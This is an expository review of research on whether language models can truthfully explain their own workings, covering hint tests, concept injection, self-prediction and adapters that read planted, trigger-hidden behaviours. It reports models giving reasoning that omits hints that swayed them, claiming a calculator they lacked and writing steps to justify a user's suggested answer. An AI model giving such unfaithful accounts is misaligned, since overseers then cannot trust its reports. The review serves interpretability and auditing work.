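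Activations also show only what the network did on one input. In the version of the network with the extra neuron ReLU(x − 1000), a report based on the activations for x = 3 couldn't reveal what happens above 1,000. Some self-descriptions do go beyond a single run. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites models that could describe themselves as risk-seeking after fine-tuning on risky decisions. Fine-tuning changed both their behaviour and their self-descriptions, but describing a general tendency is much less than explaining what the weights compute.

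### What training rewards

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "I multiplied 17 by 20 first", and the model gives it a probability of 90%. The loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, whatever happens inside the network. A model that calculates 17 × 24 by splitting 24 into 20 and 4 gets the same loss as one that has memorised the answer 408, so training on this sentence doesn't reward either model for describing its method correctly. Later training often rewards replies that people rate highly, but the raters can't see the mechanism either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe the general mistake as treating text that a model learned to produce alongside a process as if it were a report on that process.

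Even so, ordinary training can reward some kinds of self-knowledge. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, and the one it recalls is right 60% of the time. If it gives that answer a probability of 60%, its average loss is

−0.6 · ln 0.6 − 0.4 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

If it gives the answer 99%, its average loss is

−0.6 · ln 0.99 − 0.4 · ln 0.01 ≈ 1.85.

A model predicts better when its probabilities match the reliability of its recall. Comșa and Shanahan cite the philosopher Robert Long's view that this ability to model uncertainty is a rudimentary form of introspection. But that ability concerns how likely an answer is to be right, not how the network arrived at it. It is harder to see why predicting human text would reward an accurate account of how the network multiplies, since the people who wrote the text were describing how they themselves multiply.

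Developers could also train models to report accurately on themselves. Comșa and Shanahan discuss a proposal by Ethan Perez and Long to train models on questions about themselves that have known answers, in the hope that accuracy would carry over to questions whose answers aren't known. Comșa and Shanahan object that this might produce a "mysterious" ability, with no way to trace how a model's states lead to its reports. The reporter problem arises here too, because a model could score well by predicting what the graders believe. The premise about training therefore holds for ordinary training but leaves open what special training could achieve.

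### Explanations that human writing supplies

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model wrote a six-line poem and described a six-step process, from brainstorming to revision. The last step included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not have done. A human poet might well have done so, and training text contains many people's accounts of how they write.

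Some of the other steps could be partly true. For example, the model wrote that it had chosen a simple rhyme scheme, and the rhyme in its first two lines did make similar rhymes later more likely. But Comșa and Shanahan find it far more plausible that the account mimics how people describe their writing than that its content has a relevant causal link to the model's internal states.

Even a perfect imitation of human explanations would leave a lot out. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) argues that people's explanations are necessarily incomplete, and that even for a simple language task they may restate a conclusion without giving the steps that lead to it. An explanation's apparent honesty doesn't make it more reliable either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the model that most readily described its own stereotyping also depended most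 on stereotypes in its judgements.

Nobody could have guessed from human writing which arbitrary Docker conventions one adapter had learned, or that another adapter checked its inventory before the winning move. Questions about such facts test self-explanation better than questions about multiplication do, because a plausible guess would usually be wrong.

### When a true explanation is weak evidence

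Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model splits the 24 when it multiplies 17 by 24, and the model then writes that it did. How much this should change our estimate depends on how often the model would write the same thing if it had used another method.

| Chance of this explanation if the model splits the 24 | Chance of it if the model uses another method | Our new estimate that it splits the 24 |
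|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 95% | 19% | 83% |

The explanation in the first row is not evidence, even if it is true, while the one in the second row is fairly good evidence, even though it is sometimes false. The words are the same in both rows, so we can't tell which row we are in by reading them more carefully. We need an independent check of how the explanation changes when the mechanism changes, and the wrong-adapter control measures the same thing for weight readers.

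An explanation can be useful without being evidence about the model. In Sarkar's example of a system that writes spreadsheet formulas, users mostly want to know what a formula does, and they can check the explanation against the formula. Self-explanations can also suggest what to investigate. Africa (2026), in *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods*, sees reason for optimism because a model's states drive its own behaviour, whereas an outside tool has to learn from scratch what they mean. But it is hard to show that a fluent explanation is connected to the cause of the behaviour, so Africa considers these methods useful for generating hypotheses but not yet for safety cases (arguments that a system is safe to use).

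### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists raised the same doubts about people long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon". The researchers later asked them to name a detergent, expecting the pair to make them think of Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked for reasons, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

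In another study, 52 people in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by considering which causes are plausible, not by observing their own thinking. If so, someone who wasn't there should give similar answers. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a job application, rated the applicant, and said how details such as a spilled cup of coffee had affected their ratings. Outsiders who hadn't read the application guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

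| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggest that a report shows awareness of a mental process only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

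These studies don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. The word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who gave those answers would probably have given them anyway, and some of their stated reasons may have been correct. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge this kind of problem. They also say that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

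The comparison with language models is helpful but imperfect. Nisbett and Wilson think that people have private knowledge of their sensations, plans and focus of attention, even if they can't observe the processes that connect them. We can't assume that a model's reports have even this basis. People's theories about why people act are also about the right kind of system, while a model that applies them to itself may claim to have done something it didn't do, such as reading a poem aloud. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares models' false explanations to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries give false reasons for their behaviour. But these patients sincerely believe what they say, and a model can produce a similar explanation whether or not it believes anything.

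In other respects, models have the advantage. The activations behind a model's answer stay available while it writes the explanation, whereas a person may forget why they chose something. Researchers can also rerun a model from the same point, change one activation and see whether its explanation changes. They can't do this with a person, so we can't infer from the human results how good a model's self-reports could become.

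### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about when an accurate self-report counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan require only that a causal process link the internal state to the report. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The model gives each candidate token a score s and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. If the only two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the first has an 88% chance of being chosen at T = 0.5 and a 66% chance at T = 1.5.

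The model doesn't receive its sampling temperature as input, but it can infer it from its own writing. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and inferred from this plain sentence that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and inferred that its temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan consider this a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report. They offer it as an illustration and did not measure how often such reports are right.

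Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too weak. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but few would call this introspection, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. When Song and colleagues tested models on their sampling temperature, the models judged their own no more accurately than they judged other models'.

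Song and colleagues instead require privileged access, meaning that a model can identify its own states more reliably than any outsider could with the same or less computation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an everyday example. You can tell that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to rely on it.

Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report on its own state. The report must be accurate, must change if the state changes, and must not depend on the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also register the state internally before reporting it. In Lindsey's example of how a report could fail the last condition, someone stimulates a model's neurons so that it tends to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because of the stimulation, without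 first recognising the thought.

The definitions give different results for the same reports:

| Report | Causal link (Comșa and Shanahan) | Privileged access (Song and colleagues) | Lindsey's four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a transformer", repeated from training | no | no | no |
| Temperature, judged from its own sentence | yes | no | no |
| An inserted concept, named before it affects the text | yes | yes, if outsiders would need more computation | yes, if the model registers it before reporting it |

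Which definition to use depends on what we want to know. Judging the temperature from a sentence can provide evidence about the temperature, even if an outsider could do it equally well. Privileged access matters when we want to know whether asking the model tells us more than studying it from outside. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about AI agents in general, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did no better than outsiders. Even privileged access wouldn't guarantee a good explanation, since a report can be better than any outsider's guess and still be wrong most of the time.

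### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation written after an answer can't have helped to produce that answer. But many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and each token they write becomes input for the tokens that follow. For 17 × 24, a model might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" and then add the two. If someone changes the 340 to 350 before the model continues, a model that relies on the written steps will answer 418. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into their reasoning.

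Sarkar says it makes no difference whether a user asks for an answer and its explanation together or separately. That is true if the model writes the answer first, but if it writes the explanation first, the explanation can affect the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes written reasoning that is part of the computation from written reasoning that rationalises an answer the model would have given anyway. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that models can't complete some tasks without writing out their steps. On those tasks, at least some of the text must be part of the computation.

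Even then, the text gives only intermediate results. It shows that the model used 340, but not how the network worked out 17 × 20. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who mistook an intermediate result in his own thinking for an explanation. He said he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. But this didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's name.

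In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, because it often differs from the hidden computation that produces the answer. They support using it for communication and monitoring, but want researchers to verify it before treating it as an explanation.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to call an omission unfaithful. Some tests put a hint in the prompt and count the written reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the model doesn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. For example, a model might follow a hint that the answer to a multiplication problem is 408 and also do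 the multiplication correctly. Its written steps would then be true, but the user couldn't learn from them that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

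## Testing what models say about themselves

Researchers have checked models' self-explanations against several kinds of independent evidence. They have traced a calculation through a network, added hints to prompts, compared models' predictions about themselves with what the models did, and put concepts directly into models' activations. Except where noted, these models had no training in explaining themselves.

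### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. Their method, circuit tracing, splits the activations into features and estimates how strongly each one affects the others. They found two paths that run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at "a sum near 92".
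- The other path finds the last digit. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 switch on a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which then switches on "a sum ending in 5".

One path gives a rough sum, near 92, and the other gives the last digit, 5. Neither is enough on its own, but together they give the answer without any step that carries a 1. If "near 92" covers the numbers from 88 to 97, the only one that ends in 5 is 95.

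When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Children learn this method at school, but the model didn't use it. Its answer is partly right, because the network does combine the 6 and the 9. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition and to do it in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, but it developed the two paths because they helped it get sums right.

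An intervention supports the tracing. The table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't mention addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. There it helps the model predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix, a spiral that moves forward as it turns. The models add by combining rotations, much like turning a dial numbered 0 to 9. If the dial starts at 0, turning it by 6 and then by 9 leaves it at 5.

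The 36 + 59 example proves that a model can give a fluent, mathematically correct account of a method it didn't use, but one sum in one model can't show how often this happens. The question was also ambiguous, because people who ask "how did you get that?" often want a way to check the answer, which the schoolbook method provides.

### Hints in the prompt

One way to test a model's explanation is to add a hint that changes its answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the hint. This is much quicker than tracing a calculation. Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They either suggested an answer or arranged the worked examples so that the right option was always "A". Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by up to 36 percentage points. They read 426 explanations of answers that followed the hint, and only one mentioned it.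 The others gave reasons that suited the new answer. One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from outside "the eighteen" was plausible. Without the hint, the model explained that such shots are part of football, but with the hint it explained that the phrase suggested a different sport.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

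Percentages like these need a correction because a model may change its answer from one run to the next even without a hint. Suppose 100 answers change to the hinted option and 20 of the explanations mention the hint. If 20 of the 100 answers would have changed anyway, the hint didn't cause those changes, so they should be left out of the calculation. The correct rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%, rather than 20%.

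The researchers who traced the addition also compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal calculation. For the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched what the network did. The cosine of 23,423 was too hard for the model to work out directly. In one case it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the tracing suggested that it had guessed. In another, a user had proposed an answer, and the model wrote steps that would lead to it. A reader without the tracing would have had trouble telling which parts of the written reasoning to believe.

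Tests with hints cover only the influences that researchers thought to add. An explanation that mentions the hint may still be wrong about what else influenced the answer.

### Predicting what the model will do

Suppose a model has classed a patient as high risk for heart disease, and a clinician asks what would have to change for it to predict low risk. The model's answer is a claim about its own behaviour, which anyone can check by giving it the altered case in a new conversation. Mayne's *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* summarises a 2025 test of this kind with seven models and three datasets.

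In Mayne's example, the patient is a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, and the model would in fact switch to low risk at 110. Its answer could be wrong, uninformative or helpful:

| The model says it would predict low risk at | What it actually predicts there | What the clinician learns |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | high risk | something false |
| 110 | low risk | where the model's decision changes |
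| 80 | low risk | only that it changes somewhere between 80 and 135 |

Checking whether a smaller change would have been enough requires the model's predictions for all the alternatives. Mayne and his co-authors therefore used simple tables of cases, such as houses with their features, and collected a prediction for each case before asking for any explanations.

When models were asked to change a case so that it would give a different prediction, nearly all their answers worked, but many made much larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little and the prediction stayed the same. A clinician who trusted such an answer might prescribe drugs to lower a patient's blood pressure slightly, and then find that the model still predicted high risk.

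The high success rate in the first version is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone could guess that a very large improvement in blood pressure would lower the predicted risk. Guessing helps much less in the second version, where the models mostly failed. The most advanced models did only slightly better than weaker ones. Mayne reports that the models' written reasoning contained no attempts to predict their own answers, and that telling them to do so hardly helped.

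Some other tests have had better results. In a paper on introspection, Lindsey describes a study by Laine and colleagues in which models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus predicted their own outputs fairly well. But when two rules fitted a situation equally well, the models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would use.

A model's correct prediction about itself is evidence of privileged access only if an outsider would do worse. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and another to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model was more accurate, which they took as a sign that it had privileged access.

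Song and colleagues have a different explanation, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. Suppose a model correctly predicts a distantly related model 50% of the time, a closely related one 60% of the time and itself 65% of the time. The 65% may simply continue the trend, because the model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Song and colleagues found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what they would expect from similarity.

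Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, without any explicit awareness of how it processes them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Binder's models could have simulated the situation and read off the result. In the same way, someone can accurately predict whether a joke would make them laugh by telling it to themselves, but this doesn't explain why the joke is funny.

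### Behaviours learned in fine-tuning

Models do better when the question is about a tendency they acquired in fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices, using examples that never described the tendency. They then asked the models to describe their attitude when choosing between two lotteries, and the models answered that they were risk-seeking. The prompt contained no examples from which the models could have inferred this.

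The answer "risk-seeking" could still be a guess, since there are only a few common attitudes to risk. Plunkett and colleagues made guessing much harder. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices in which each factor had a randomly generated level of importance. For example, a model might learn to treat a flat's size as three times as important as its location. The models could then report these levels fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

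This is some of the best evidence that a self-report can contain information about what fine-tuning changed, but it doesn't show that the models observe themselves making decisions. As Singh and colleagues note, Plunkett's models may have stored the levels of importance as a fact about themselves, just as a person can know their blood type without sensing it.

Lindsey describes another experiment, in which Wang and colleagues let fine-tuning change only a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the activations. The model still described itself as risk-seeking. Lindsey takes this as a sign that such self-descriptions rely partly on introspection. There may be a simpler explanation, because Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can leave a constant bias towards its subject. Such a bias towards the idea of risk could make a model both choose risky options and call itself "risk-seeking",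 without recognising anything about itself. This explanation would be less plausible for Plunkett's results, because those models had to report several levels of importance.

### States that researchers read from the activations

Researchers can also ask a model to report something they have measured inside it. Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They chose a direction in the model's activations and split the descriptions into two groups by how strongly the activations for each one pointed in that direction. They then showed the model examples labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

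But the labels may also be predictable from the text. If the direction separates kind actions from cruel ones, a model that has seen a few examples can label the rest by judging whether each action is kind. Singh and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion weights. They shuffled the labels before choosing the direction, so that it no longer followed any obvious meaning. A model that could read its activations should still have been able to report the direction, since it was just as definite. Instead, accuracy dropped almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

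They found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which used prompts that contradict what a model knows, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to sort each prompt into one of three groups, based on how strongly their activations favoured the true answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%, where guessing gives about 33%. A simple classifier that saw only a pair of words from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later activations, scored 50% and 57%. The classifier learned from many more examples than the models did, so its higher scores don't make it a better judge, but they do show that it could beat guessing without access to the state that the models were supposedly reporting.

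### Putting a concept into the model

When researchers inject a concept into a model's activations, they know which concept is there, and the model can't learn it from the prompt. Lindsey did this with nine Claude models and some of their variants. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before a model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into it, injected the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

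*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) writes the injection as

h ← h + αv,

where h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the concept's pattern, rescaled to length one, and α is the strength. If h = (1, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the activations become (4, 6), and the rest of the network continues from there.

Because the pattern itself pushes a model to write about bread, Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. On 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect one. (A model that gave false alarms 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials without one.)

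In this experiment, a report of an injected thought was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial was only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose half of 200 trials contain an injection, and Opus 4.1 denies every injection it fails to report correctly. It would then report 20 injections and deny one in the other 180 trials, wrongly in 80 of them.

Lindsey also checked whether the injections made the model more likely to answer yes to anything, but they didn't increase its yes answers to unrelated questions. Another possibility was that the injections pushed the model to claim a detection so that it could talk about the concept. He therefore asked it to discuss any concept if it noticed nothing, which let it mention the injected concept without claiming a detection. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random patterns worked much less well, and only at high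 strengths, where the model reported them in 9 of 100 trials.

A successful trial is evidence only that the model detected the injected thought and named it correctly. Models sometimes added that the thought felt intense or stood out unnaturally, but the experiment could not confirm this. Performance also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

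Another of his experiments is closer to ordinary self-explanation. He inserted the word "bread" as a model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked the model whether it had meant to write that. The model normally said it was an accident. But when he added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from before the reply, it often said it had meant to, and gave a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect. So the model's answer about its intention depended on its earlier activations, as a faithful report should, but the reason it gave was invented.

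### What the model detects

Researchers have repeated the injection experiment with other models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. They find the effect is strongest when a model answers as the assistant character it acquired in later training. This agrees with Lindsey's finding that models with only their initial training on text gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

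Detecting an injection and identifying it seem to be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that large open models can notice that something is wrong without reliably identifying the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete things such as apples. An auditor trying to learn what a model is representing would get a warning but might draw the wrong conclusion about its cause.

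A model may be able to detect more than it reports under a particular prompt. In one experiment, adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work in a language model raised detection from 0.3% to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's guesses among nine concepts also became more informative, rising from 0.62 to 1.05 bits, about a third of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed for perfect identification.

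Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect injections or just notice that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial was either normal or injected, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is strange here" were true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

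Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result, with few false alarms on normal trials. But they also often mistook the strange prompts for injections. That could be because the only other answer was that nothing had happened, so Singh and colleagues added a third answer for changes to the prompt. Llama then did about as well as guessing and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Google's Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original effect and failed the new test.

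They conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularities could explain the reports. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The program would often be right, and its reports would depend on the activations, but few people would call this introspection. They don't claim that models lack introspection, and they expect that researchers could train models to tell the two kinds of change apart.

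They also couldn't test the Claude models, which did best in Lindsey's experiments and showed some ability to separate injections from text. Lindsey had injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence. The model could repeat the sentence correctly when asked to, and could name the concept when asked what word it was thinking about. All the models he tested did this well above chance, which suggests they weren't simply mistaking the injection for something they had read. However, they never had to decide whether a strange state came from a prompt or an injection.

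### The part of a model's activity that it can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) may explain why models can report only some of what they compute. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and that a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate thought through a shared "workspace". The paper looks for something that works similarly in language models and takes no position on whether they have experiences.

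It starts with the Jacobian lens, a method for finding what a model could put into words. The method assigns a direction in the activations to every token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to write "soccer", now or later in the text. The researchers calculate this effect as a slope and average it over a thousand texts, because a pattern might lead to the word "soccer" in one text without standing for soccer in general.

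When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. They then swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged, and the model answered "rugby".

Next, they extracted patterns for concepts as Lindsey had and split each one into a part that the lens directions could describe and a remainder. They used each part to swap one concept for another, as they had with soccer and rugby, and made all the changes the same size.

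| What they exchanged | How often the new concept reached the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of each pattern that the lens can describe (6–7% of its variance) | 59% |
| The remainder (about 93%) | 5% |

Most of what the model can report about the concept therefore comes from the small part of the pattern. Even the 5% disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers. Injecting the two parts in an experiment like Lindsey's gave a similar result.

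The researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, which makes this finding less surprising. But the same directions also matter for reasoning that the model never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the part that the lens can describe changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the remainder couldn't affect the lens directions.

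Much of what a model does works without this part of its activations, however. Given a passage in Spanish, the model correctly named the language. When researchers swapped Spanish for French in these activations, it answered "French" and gave "bonjour" as the word for "hello" in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's summary lists correct grammar and the recall of simple facts among the abilities that remain when researchers block these activations.

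In some cases a model can use information that isn't in the reportable part. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared and the model answered 46. Exchanging the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke its lines. Its original answer was therefore accurate about the text but didn't explain how it had decided where to end a line.

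The lens may also explain some of the false guesses in injection experiments. When the researchers injected no thought but made Sonnet 4.5 claim that it had detected one, its most likely guess was "elephant". That word already ranked near the top of the lens's output while the model read the question. The guess was wrong as a report of an injection, but it may have reflected something in the activations.

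The lens is only approximate. Each of its directions stands for a single token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express, and it may miss reportable information in the early layers. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to others.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from asking models for different kinds of facts. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 across the layers of Claude Opus 4.5. A model with access to these numbers could report its intermediate results correctly and still be unable to explain how it got 21 from 4 + 17. This would fit the case of 36 + 59, where the model answered correctly but misdescribed its method. But nobody has checked whether the table features and the estimate of size lie outside the part of the activations that the model can report.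 Exchanging number words often failed to change the model's answers, perhaps because it calculates with small numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

Researchers also use different standards of success. Suppose a model reports an injection on 40 of 100 injected trials and names the right concept in 20 of those 40. It never reports one on 100 normal trials, but it does on 40 of 100 trials that have a strange prompt and no injection. This model can notice that something is unusual, but it identifies the concept in only half of the injections it reports, and it can't tell an injection from a strange prompt. Researchers could agree on these results and still disagree about whether the model introspects, depending on which of these abilities they require.

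Some of these tests rule out guessing better than others. Ji-An's labels followed the meaning of the text, and a very low blood pressure was an easy guess in the first version of Mayne's test. Random levels of importance and injected concepts are much harder to guess, yet Plunkett's models reported their random levels fairly well, and Opus 4.1 named some of the injected concepts.

The accuracy of a model's self-descriptions seems to depend more on whether training has connected them to what they describe. Fine-tuning a model on risky choices changes the same network that later answers questions about risk, so both its choices and its answers can reflect the change. There is no comparable reason for ordinary training to connect an addition table in the network to what the model writes about adding.

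## Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can create the missing connection deliberately by training a model on statements about itself that they already know are correct. For example, they can plant a behaviour in a model and then train the model to describe it. They can also measure something inside the model with another interpretability method and train the model to report the result.

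### One reporting adapter for thousands of models

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduce Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that involves planting thousands of behaviours. They fine-tune many copies of a base model M, each to be a fan of a different topic. For the NBA, the American basketball league, they have another language model answer questions as an NBA fan, then fine-tune a copy of M on the answers. Because they chose the topic, they know the right answer to "What topic were you trained on?"

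They then train one extra adapter, A, to work with all the fine-tuned models. In each training step, they attach A to a fine-tuned model Mᵢ, ask the question q, and adjust A to make the right answer yᵢ more likely. The base model and the planted weight differences stay fixed. For n models, the loss is

L(A) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ with A attached).

Suppose there are two models, one trained on the NBA and one on jazz. If they give their own topics probabilities of 50% and 80%, respectively, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22)/2 ≈ 0.46. If A instead made both models answer "NBA" with 98% probability and "jazz" with 1%, the loss would be (0.02 + 4.61)/2 ≈ 2.3. To do well, A must make each model's answer depend on what that model learned. All the models get the same question and the same A, so only their planted weight differences can make their answers differ. This setup serves the same purpose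 as a wrong-adapter control.

To make the test harder, Goel and colleagues hid each topic behind a trigger. The NBA model mentions basketball only if the prompt starts with "Your SEP code is" and three particular digits. On other prompts, training kept its answers close to M's. The researchers trained A on 4,660 of these models and tested it on 100 with new topics. An AI judge scored how well each answer matched the true topic, from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning nearly identical. For example, the answer "looping" scored 2 when the true topic was the Möbius strip.

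| How Goel and colleagues looked for the topic in Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 |
| Have another model guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Attach A and ask | 4.76 |

The method with 20 ordinary questions did better than an AI agent that could send 20 queries to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It did about as well as A when Goel and colleagues added the trigger to every question, but an auditor wouldn't normally know the trigger. They trained A only on rank-one weight differences, but it also worked on higher-rank ones and on full fine-tunes, though less reliably on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

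In a second test, each model learned 100 invented news stories about the same event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The model had to supply the headline, which did not appear as a sentence in any of the stories. A new adapter, trained on 8,760 of these models, scored 4.22. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter only 1.22 on the topic models, hardly better than asking without an adapter. Goel and colleagues blame the small size and low diversity of the training sets.

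### Describing a topic or just releasing it

One objection is that A may only set off the planted behaviour. If A activates the concept of basketball in the NBA model, as the trigger would, the model only has to name that concept, which is much simpler than examining its own weights.

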